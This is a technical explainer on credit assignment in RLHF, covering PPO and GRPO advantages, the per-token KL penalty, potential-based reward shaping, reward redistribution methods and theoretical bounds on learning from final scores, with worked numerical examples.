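# Credit assignment and dense rewards when a language model's whole response gets one score

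## What does a model learn from when a whole response gets one score?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and sampling one. Usually, people compare pairs of finished responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they preferred. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model's probabilities so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model scores each response only once, after the last token, but a response may contain hundreds or thousands of tokens. The algorithm has to determine from that one score how much more or less likely to make each token. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

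A reward model gives each response a single score because it is trained on people's choices between whole responses, which don't record which sentences decided the choice. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, in which one added layer takes the network's internal state at the end-of-sequence token and outputs the score.

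Training on mathematics or code often replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result, but the program also gives the whole response a single score. In one of the textbook's examples, the model adds up the primes below 20. A short script extracts the final answer from the text, and the reward is 1 if that answer is 77. The script doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

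### One choice or many

Reinforcement learning has two formal descriptions of this set-up. Both treat the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible choice.

The simpler description is a contextual bandit, in which the policy is given a context, makes one choice and receives one reward. Here the prompt is the context and the whole response is the choice. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes a training method that uses this description, points out that the number of choices grows exponentially with response length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>2500</sup> possible responses of 500 tokens. The advantage of this description, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is that the policy has no environment to explore.

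The other description is a Markov decision process, in which the policy makes a series of choices and each one leads to a new state. For language models, *From r to Q* (2024) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, the action as the next token, and the next state as the old one with that token appended. These transitions are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the policy's sampling. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds the usual reward, which is zero at every step before the end, and a discount factor of 1. A discount below 1 makes later rewards count for less, which is useful for a robot or a game player, but in a single response it would reduce the credit given to early tokens merely because they came early.

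Some papers disagree over whether the token-level description adds anything. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) calls the token-level notation a source of misconception, because the gradient worked out token by token reduces to the bandit gradient. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) and *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) object that the bandit view ignores how a language model produces text and leaves no place for feedback on a single token. The two positions are compatible, because the first is about the objective and the second is about what one can do with it. When the only reward is the terminal one, both descriptions give the same objective and the same expected gradient, since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The token view adds a way to give a partial response its own value.

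### The policy gradient

Training aims to maximize the expected score over prompts and sampled responses. The score itself doesn't depend on the model's parameters, but the probability of each response does, and that is enough to work out which way to move them. The result is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

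Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $J$ is the expected score. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen token more likely. Credit assignment means choosing the multiplier $\Psi_t$, which sets how far to move in that direction. A negative multiplier makes the token less likely.

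The simplest multiplier for each token's gradient, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, is the return, the sum of all rewards in the response. A token can't affect rewards that came before it, so a common refinement is to use the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from position $t$ to the end. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that dropping the earlier rewards doesn't change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 for any parameters, so the probability-weighted average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over those tokens is zero. The average stays zero when multiplied by anything fixed before the model picks the token, including the earlier rewards. The refinement makes no difference when the only reward is a final score, because the reward-to-go then equals that score at every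 position.

The same proof permits something more useful. One can subtract a baseline, any number that doesn't depend on the token chosen, and the expected gradient stays the same while its variance can fall. A natural baseline is the value $V(s_t)$, the expected reward-to-go from the partial response $s_t$ if the current policy finishes it. What remains after the subtraction estimates the advantage, which measures how much better the chosen token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Because transitions are deterministic, the advantage has a simple form:

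$$A_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero for every token before the last, so each of those tokens' advantage is the change it makes in the expected final score. No reward follows the last token, so its advantage is the final score minus the last value.

### How PPO and GRPO assign credit

Nobody knows the true values, and the two best-known algorithms deal with that differently. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for its instruction-following model InstructGPT in 2022, trains a critic, a further network that predicts the reward-to-go at every position. The algorithm computes the error $\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ from the critic's predictions. It then combines the errors from each token onward by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which with a discount of 1 is

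$$A_t^{\mathrm{GAE}}=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

At $\lambda=0$, a token is credited only with its own change in predicted value, a signal that has little noise but includes all the critic's errors. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final score minus $V(s_t)$, which is noisy but unbiased even if the critic is bad. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. At that setting, a change in predicted value counts about half as much for a token 14 positions earlier and less than 1% as much for a token 100 positions earlier, so the final score has little direct effect on the opening of a long response. It affects the opening through the critic, whose predictions for promising openings rise over many updates.

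DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in its DeepSeekMath paper and later used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the result as its advantage. Suppose one response out of eight is correct and scores 1, while the other seven score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each token of the correct response gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each token of the others gets about −0.38. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the scores produce no update.

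An invented example shows the difference. A four-token response scores 1 on a task where the score is either 1 or 0. The values before the four tokens are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and the critic's estimates of them are exact. The last column uses a group baseline of 0.5 without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Token | Value before it | GAE, λ = 0 | GAE, λ = 0.95 | GAE, λ = 1 | Group baseline |
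|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The λ = 0 column holds the true advantages. Token 2 raised the value most, perhaps by committing to the right method, and token 4 removed the remaining doubt. The four numbers sum to 0.5, the gap between the final score and the value at the start. The group baseline gives all four tokens 0.5. In the λ = 0.95 column, token 1 gets almost as much as token 2 even though it didn't change the value, because GAE at this setting passes a jump in value back to the tokens just before it. I think this is a little surprising if one expects a critic to pick out the decisive token. At its usual setting, PPO distinguishes between tokens much less sharply than the phrase "token-level credit" suggests.

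### Right on average, and noisy

Giving token 1 the same credit as token 2 is a mistake for this one response, but the error averages out over many responses. Half of the responses that begin with token 1 fail, so token 1 gets +0.5 about as often as −0.5, and its credit averages zero. Once token 2 is in place, nine responses in ten succeed, so its credit averages 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is its true advantage.

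Token 3 also gets 0.4 on average, although it contributed nothing. But 0.4 is the average over all the tokens the policy might have chosen at that point, and a multiplier common to all the choices cancels in the expected update, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change it. Token 4 always gets 0.5, which is 0.1 above that average. So the uniform signal and the true advantages lead to the same expected update.

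Giving every token the same score adds variance to the learning signal. On a pass/fail task with a pass rate of one half, a token that has no influence on the outcome has a true advantage of zero, but its multiplier in any one response is +0.5 or −0.5. If only one token in a 1,000-token response affects the outcome, the other 999 all get such multipliers, and only averaging over many samples removes their effect.

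The gradient estimate is exactly right on average when the advantage is the raw score minus a baseline that doesn't depend on the response. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a close relative of GRPO, meets this condition by using the mean score of the other responses in the group as the baseline. GRPO includes the response's own score in the mean, which only rescales the advantage by a constant, but its other two adjustments change the relative weights of prompts and responses. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong. The standard loss also averages over the length of each response, so a token in a short response counts for more than one in a long response. With both adjustments, all the tokens within a response still get the same weight.

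A good critic would reduce the noise, but Shen and colleagues say that using one roughly doubles the memory and compute, since the critic has to match the policy in capacity. They also describe critics as unstable under the sparse or binary rewards typical of language-model training. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all current methods instead assign credit from full returns, which leaves the noise in, though they note that some researchers expect critics to help on long tasks.

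### The per-token penalty

Standard RLHF does contain one reward at every token. A policy that chases the reward model's score without restraint can drift into text that the reward model overrates, so training penalizes it for moving away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In PPO-style training the reward at each token before the last is

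$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

and the last token gets the same term plus the reward model's score. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This reward is dense, but it carries no information about quality. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a token with a probability of 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference policy gets a reward of about $-0.035$, whether it begins a correct step or a false one. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference policy gets a small positive reward, again regardless of quality. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes the RLHF signal as very sparse, with no relevant feedback on intermediate tokens apart from this term.

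The algorithms apply the penalty in different places. PPO subtracts it from each token's reward before computing advantages, so a token's reward-to-go includes the penalties on later tokens, and the critic learns to predict the score minus the penalties. RLOO subtracts the total penalty from the response's score, which spreads it evenly over all the tokens. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead of changing the rewards. Several recent recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists those for the open model OLMo 3 and Mistral's Magistral among them. These recipes use only the outcome score and any format or language checks that go with it.

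### Three things called "dense"

Papers in this area use "dense" to mean three different things, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

A dense reward is given at many points within a response. Examples are the KL penalty and the scores of a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. Adding rewards changes the sum that the policy maximizes, so it can change which response is best. The KL penalty is meant to do this, so that the policy balances a high score against drift from the reference model. The classic exception is potential-based shaping, which adds to each reward the change in some function of the current state and leaves the best response unchanged.

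Computing token-level advantages from a terminal reward doesn't change the goal of training. PPO computes a separate advantage for every token, even when the only reward is one score at the end, to give a finer estimate of each token's contribution to that score. A poor critic can make these estimates wrong and push the policy in the wrong direction, but a better critic would correct them. It would not correct a badly chosen dense reward, and would only help the policy reach the wrong goal sooner.

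A model can also learn from a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the model in training writes a response, a stronger model gives its probabilities for the tokens at each position, and training moves the first model's probabilities toward them. Shen and colleagues treat the original form of this as lying outside reward maximization, because it replaces the expected score with a measure of distance from the teacher. Hybrids keep the score as the objective and add the teacher's signal to GRPO's update. Wang and colleagues report that for Alibaba's smaller Qwen 3 models, distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning for comparable gains. But that recipe began with distillation on text the small models hadn't written themselves, and a teacher's probabilities contain knowledge that an outcome score doesn't, so I wouldn't attribute the whole reduction to the denser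 signal.

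## When does spreading a reward over tokens leave the training goal unchanged?

Extra rewards along the way can teach a policy to collect them instead of finishing the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures like this to the form of the added reward, and proved that one form never changes which policy is best.

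### The shaping theorem

That form starts from a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every state (for a language model, the prompt plus the response so far). Potential-based shaping adds the following reward to each move from one state to the next:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With no discounting, the reward added for moving to a state of higher potential is subtracted again for moving back, so riding the bicycle in a circle adds no net reward. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the added rewards if and only if it is optimal without them. For this to hold when $\gamma=1$, every episode must also end, and the potential must be zero at the end.

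The proof is short for a response of $T$ tokens with no discounting. The shaping rewards from token $t$ onward telescope, meaning that each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\left[\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\right]=\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_t)=-\Phi(s_t)$$

The result doesn't depend on any token from $t$ onward. Shaping therefore lowers the expected reward-to-go of every candidate token at position $t$ by the same amount, so the best candidate stays the best.

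Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the general proof, which also covers random transitions and discounting. The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. This matters for RLHF, where the KL penalty keeps the policy away from the highest-scoring response. Shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it doesn't change the trade-off between the score and the KL penalty.

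As a partial converse, Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse action optimal, unless one knows more about the decision process. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus proved a similar theorem in 1975, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

When a model generates text, the response only grows, so there is only one way to reach each partial response. Any per-token reward that depends only on the text so far is then a difference in potential, where the potential of a partial response is the sum of the rewards collected on the way to it. Adding such a reward therefore leaves the training goal unchanged only if the potential is the same for every finished response to a prompt. Suppose training adds 0.1 for each reasoning step. A ten-step response ends with a potential of 1.0 and a three-step response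 with 0.3, so training favors responses with more steps. To restore the original goal, training would have to subtract the accumulated bonus at the last token.

### A potential works as a baseline

If the only original reward is a final score $R$, the shaped reward-to-go at token $t$ is $R-\Phi(s_t)$. The potential is therefore a baseline and can change only the noise in the gradient estimate.

In the four-token example from the previous section, the score was 1 and the values before each token were 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. If we use those values as the potential and set the potential to zero at the end, the shaped rewards are 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.1, which are the true advantages. The rewards-to-go are 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which are the advantages GAE gives at $\lambda=1$ with an exact critic.

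A badly chosen potential has the same effect as a badly chosen baseline. On a pass/fail task with a pass rate of one half, the mean squared multiplier of a token with no influence on the outcome is 0.5 without a baseline. It falls to 0.25 with a potential of 0.5 and rises to 20.5 with a potential of 5. The optimal policy is the same in all three cases, but training with a potential of 5 would need far more samples to find it.

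The effect also depends on the algorithm. GRPO and RLOO compare whole responses, and shaping changes every response's total by $-\Phi$ of the prompt, so subtracting the group mean removes the change. In PPO, shaping changes the critic's target from $V$ to $V-\Phi$. Once the critic has learned the new target, the shaped errors $\delta_t$ equal the unshaped ones for any $\lambda$, so shaping helps only while the critic is still learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a related result for algorithms that learn Q-values, the expected returns of individual actions. Adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values, so the potential acts as a first guess at the values.

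### Dividing the score

Reward redistribution divides the existing score among the tokens without changing the total. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) calls two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Return-equivalent processes have the same optimal policies, because an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

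Any division whose parts add up to the original score for every response meets this definition. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all responses, of each response's probability times its total reward, and the division changes neither. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that potential-based shaping is a special case, in which the added rewards sum to zero once one subtracts a suitable constant from the potential.

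Some divisions are easier to learn from than others. The paper calls a division optimal if the expected future reward is zero after every step, so that a step's own reward includes its whole effect. This happens when the expected reward for a step equals the change in expected return that the step causes. For a language model with only a final score, that change is $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ for every token after the first, which is again the true advantage.

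Nobody knows these values in advance, so RUDDER trains a recurrent neural network to predict the final return at every time step and rewards each step with the change in the prediction. A correction at the end makes up any difference between the predictions and the actual return. *RED* (2024) applies the idea to language models by scoring partial responses with the reward model. Each token's reward is the score of the text up to and including that token, minus the score of the text before it.

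### Rewards that depend on later text

Dividing a response's score among its tokens preserves the objective if the token rewards add up to that score. But PPO updates each token's probability using the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token onward. If the whole score were placed on the first token, the total would still be right, but every later token would have a reward-to-go of zero, so the policy would learn nothing about those tokens from the score.

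Leaving out earlier rewards is valid only if they don't depend on the current token. The proof in the previous section treated them as constants, a step that Siboni (2026) isolates in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that this step is valid for language-model tokens because past rewards are fixed once the context is given. If an algorithm computes the rewards from the finished response, an earlier token's reward can depend on later tokens, and the proof no longer applies.

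When each reward depends only on the text up to its own token, the reward-to-go is the score minus the sum of the earlier rewards. That sum is a baseline, so for text, a valid redistribution is equivalent to a potential. RED's rewards meet this condition, and their baseline is the reward model's score for the partial response.

In an invented example where the condition fails, the first token is always the same and the second is either A or B. The response with A scores 1.0, with 90% of that going to the first token and 10% to the second. The response with B scores 0.8, with 10% going to the first token and 90% to the second.

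| Second token | Score | Reward on the first token | Reward on the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Each row adds up to its score, but the second token gets a reward of 0.10 for A and 0.72 for B. A policy that starts with even odds has an average score of 0.9. Training on the reward-to-go moves it toward B, and its average score falls toward 0.8. More samples don't help, because the error remains after averaging. A critic doesn't help either, because it learns to predict a value between 0.10 and 0.72, which gives A a negative advantage. Reward-to-go at the second token leaves out the first token's reward, which is 0.82 higher with A. Adding 0.82 to the second token's difference of −0.62 gives the true difference of 0.2.

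The shares here are extreme, but B wins whenever the second token's share is more than 1.25 times as large with B as with A, so shares of 40% for A and 55% for B are enough to reverse the preference. The zero point of the scores also matters. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to both would fit the comparisons equally well, but the second token would then receive 1.1 for A and 9.72 for B.

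Arjona-Medina and colleagues come close to this point in their appendix. They call a redistribution causal if the expected reward at each step depends only on the sequence up to that step. Look-ahead advice, a type of shaping whose potential includes the next action, is not causal, and they warn that it "cannot be directly used for selecting the optimal action". But they warn only of high variance for methods that compute a step's contribution from later parts of the sequence. They conclude that even non-optimal redistributions "ensure correct learning". This is true of the optimal policy for the full return, but with reward-to-go updates it requires the redistribution to be causal, as RUDDER's own differences of predictions are.

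### Dividing the advantage

Some methods subtract a baseline from the score before dividing it among tokens. *ARCA* (2026) multiplies a response's advantage by nonnegative token weights that add up to 1 and may depend on the whole response. In the two-token example, a baseline of 0.9 gives advantages of +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. The second token then gets +0.01 for A and −0.09 for B, so A correctly ranks above B.

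Weighting the reward by token can still favor the wrong token when later tokens also affect the outcome. Suppose token A leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and token B 40%, with a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a baseline of 0.5. Let the token's weight be 0.9 when A fails or B succeeds, and 0.1 otherwise. On average, A then gets −0.15 and B gets +0.15, although their true advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. This can't happen if the weight depends only on the text before the token, because the weight then scales the signal for every candidate token equally.

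*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to long reasoning traces. The method splits a trace into segments, estimates how much each segment changes the model's probability of producing a reference answer and a reference solution, and normalizes the results over the finished trace. An early segment's share of the reward therefore depends on what comes after it. The shares add up to the total reward, but this doesn't guarantee that the update stays the same when each segment uses only its own share.

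Using only a token's own reward also leaves out the later rewards that the token influences. *A Formula-Driven Survey* derives the resulting error for on-policy distillation, where each token's reward is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The error is the average of the omitted later rewards multiplied by the token's gradient. According to the survey, the shortcut can still be useful, but it isn't an unbiased estimate for the whole response. RUDDER's optimal division avoids the error because the later rewards average to zero.

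### Attention weights and even smoothing

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the final score according to the reward model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each token when it computes the score. Proposition 3.1 of *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is that any policy optimal for the new rewards is also optimal for the original score. The proof uses the shaping theorem with the potential

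$$\Phi(s_t)=r_C\sum_{i<t}\alpha_i$$

where $r_C$ is the score of the finished response and $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$. The difference between two consecutive potentials appears to be the token's reward, $\alpha_t r_C$.

This is not a valid potential, because both $r_C$ and the weights come from the finished response. Two responses with the same opening can have different scores and weights, which would give the same partial response two potentials. The proof fails even if the policy always picks its most likely token, which, as the paper notes, makes the finished response a function of the partial one. Showing that a policy is optimal requires comparing its choice with other tokens, and a different token leads to a different finished response, so $r_C$ and the weights change in the middle of the subtraction.

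The potential also fails the condition that it be zero at the end of the response. The weights add up to 1, so a finished response has a potential of $r_C$, and the added rewards double the score. The paper usually keeps the total at $r_C$ by mixing the divided score with the terminal one.

The proposition's conclusion is still correct for the expected total reward. The shaping theorem can't prove it, but return equivalence can, because doubling every score keeps the scores in the same order and the mixed version leaves the totals unchanged. (If training includes a KL penalty, doubling the score also halves the penalty's relative strength.) But the experiments use PPO, which learns from rewards-to-go, and neither argument covers that update. If the attention shares were those of the two-token example, PPO would favour B unless the terminal score made up more than about three quarters of the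 mixture. The paper still reports higher average rewards than with ordinary RLHF on all three of its tasks, so any such error didn't prevent learning there, though the experiments don't show how large it was.

Even smoothing gives every token the same share of the score. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) traces it to a method called IRCR, which distributes a return uniformly over all the steps of an episode. With $T$ tokens, the reward-to-go at token $t$ is

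$$R\,\frac{T-t+1}{T}$$

If the score is spread evenly over a 500-token response, the first token gets the whole score as its reward-to-go, token 251 gets half of it and the last token gets one five-hundredth. If every response has the same length, the average update for each token still points in the right direction, but it gets smaller toward the end of the response. This is a drawback in mathematics, where the last few tokens may contain the answer.

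If response lengths vary, spreading the score evenly over tokens can make training favour a worse response. Suppose a policy has written 19 tokens. It can end with the next token and score 1.0, or continue to 100 tokens and score 0.8. If each token is credited with the rewards from that token onward, token 20 gets 0.05 in the short response and about 0.65 in the long one, so training favours the long one. A critic wouldn't correct this, since it would learn to predict the same spread-out rewards.

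### Process rewards from past successes

A recent construction keeps the best policy without using a potential or dividing the score. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, reward a robot for doing what it did in earlier successful episodes and penalize it for doing what it did in failed ones. The reward at step $h$ is

$$r_h(s,a)=r^{\mathrm{out}}(s)+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{\hat w_h^+(s,a)}{\hat w_h^-(s,a)}\right)$$

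The outcome reward $r^{\mathrm{out}}$ is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. $\hat w_h^+$ is the frequency of action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ among past successes, and $\hat w_h^-$ is the same frequency among past failures. The weight of the added term is $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the $\lambda$ of GAE, and clipping keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$.

Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the chance of success. They assume deterministic transitions, countable states and actions, episodes of equal length, and frequencies counted from past episodes. The result holds because a failing episode must at some step leave every path that led to success before. From there on, each step gets the lowest possible added reward, $-\lambda\beta$. A successful continuation gets at least that much per step, plus 1 for the success.

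Text has deterministic transitions and countable states, but responses don't all have the same length. If the rewards stopped at the end of each response, a short wrong answer would collect fewer penalties than a long correct one that the policy had never written before. Counting also helps little with long responses, because almost every partial response occurs only once. For robots, the method replaces the counts with a trained classifier, which the theorem doesn't cover. This version made reinforcement learning converge roughly twice as fast in fine-tuning a pretrained model that controls robots from images and instructions. The researchers haven't tested the method on language models.

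Success visitation matching also has a weaker guarantee than potential-based shaping, which shifts every policy's return by the same amount. It preserves only which policies are optimal. Among the others, a policy that succeeds less often can earn more reward, so when training includes a KL penalty, the new reward could change which policy is best.

### Learning speed and errors in the score

These theorems don't imply faster learning, because they describe the best policy, not the number of samples needed to find it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned faster on average than their PPO baseline on 32 of 52 Atari games and slower on the other 20. They list spurious reward signals among RUDDER's possible drawbacks. They also argue that learning can remain exponentially slow under ordinary shaping for algorithms that update each value from the next, because shaping does not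 move the delayed reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in convergence speed, although the method was less sensitive than ordinary shaping to the scale of the added rewards.

Dividing a score among tokens in a way that leaves the training goal unchanged also keeps any mistakes in the score. If a reward model overrates confident wrong answers, training still favours them, and a division that makes training more efficient may lead the policy to them sooner. *Dense Reward for Free* acknowledges this risk for its own method. In its experiments, over-optimization was no worse than with standard RLHF, but the paper says it doesn't fully explore the question.

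## How much is lost, in principle, when only the final score is seen?

A score for every step contains more information than their total, so learning from totals should take more data. Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about how much more. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the extra data needed grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, for example as its cube. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves that the number of samples needed to judge an early step from final outcomes can grow exponentially with the step's distance from the end.

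### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues start from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. One policy, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, produced them all, and each comes with the total $R$ of $H$ hidden step rewards. Their method splits the data in half and uses one half to fit a step-reward function whose sums match the totals:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2$$

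The fitted function then fills in the missing step rewards in the other half, and any algorithm that needs step rewards can learn from the result.

The danger is that errors can cancel. If $\hat r$ overrates one step by 0.5 and underrates a later one by 0.5, the totals still fit. A new policy that takes the overrated step without the underrated one would collect 0.5 in unearned reward. To limit this, Jia and colleagues assume that the data cover the steps the new policy takes:

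$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})=\max_h\,\sup_{s_h,a_h}\frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

Here $d^\pi(s_h,a_h)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s_h$ and takes action $a_h$ there. A coefficient of 10 means that the new policy takes each step at most ten times as often as the data policy did.

This is much weaker than requiring the data to cover whole trajectories. Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, and the state records only the step number. The data policy picks each option half the time, and the new policy always picks the first. At each step, the first option is twice as common under the new policy as under the data policy, but the path made up of all 20 first options is about a million times as common.

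The central lemma says that step coverage is enough to control the error in the totals. With $f=r^*-\hat r$ as the error in the step rewards and $f(\tau)$ as its sum over a trajectory,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[f(\tau)^2]\lesssim H^3\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}[f(\tau)^2]$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The proof relies on many trajectories passing through the same state. What happens after a state doesn't depend on how the policy got there, so any route in can combine with any route out. The totals can fit all these combinations only if the error is nearly the same on every common route in, and nearly the same on every common route out. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and coverage keeps them rare under the new policy.

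It follows that the expected return computed from $\hat r$ differs from the true one by at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The true function must be among the candidates, and total rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound then gains a factor of $Ve^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 at $V=1$ and 110,000 at $V=5$. When one response is far better than the other, people almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. A similar bound holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a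 separate reward model.

The coverage assumption is stronger for text than it looks, because each state contains everything written so far. The last state therefore contains the whole response, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then amounts to trajectory coverage. If each token of a 500-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes 145 times as likely. At 10% per token, the factor is about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

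A KL penalty limits this growth. The best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. With scores between 0 and 1, no response can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely, however long it is. That limit is about 7 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> at $\beta=0.05$. Step rewards don't avoid the problem, because the standard guarantees for algorithms that use them contain the same coefficient. The theorem shows that the worst case with total scores is not much worse than the worst case with step rewards, but for text both can be very bad.

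### Advantages make valid step rewards, Q-values may not

A common way to get step rewards from outcomes is to sample several endings after each step and count how many succeed. The success rate estimates the step's Q-value, the expected return after taking it. Jia and colleagues prove that a policy trained to maximize the sum of Q-values can end up worse, while the sum of advantages always has the same best policy as the original reward.

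In the paper's example, a policy makes two choices. The first leads to branch b or c and gives no reward. The second gives a reward of 1 or 0 in branch b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in branch c. The Q-values and advantages come from another policy, $\mu$, which chooses branch b and would make the worse second choice in either branch.

| Path, with the better second choice | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
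|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Maximizing the sum of Q-values leads to branch c and loses a third of the available reward. The first choice's Q-value already includes the reward that $\mu$ would get from the second choice, and the second Q-value counts it again. Advantages subtract this expected reward, so their expected sum is the policy's return minus $\mu$'s return. $\mu$'s return is the same whatever policy is being trained. For text, this is potential-based shaping with $\mu$'s value as the potential, and it works even if $\mu$ is a weak policy.

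Summing Q-values favors longer responses, just as a fixed bonus for each step does. If the success rate is 0.8 at every step, a ten-step response totals 8 points and a two-step response totals 1.6.

The theorem applies to rewards that are summed during training. A policy's own Q-value can serve as the multiplier $\Psi_t$ in the policy gradient, since it differs from the advantage only by a baseline. Another policy's advantage is a valid reward, but it can't directly replace the policy's own advantage as the multiplier, because each token must still be credited with the rewards that follow it.

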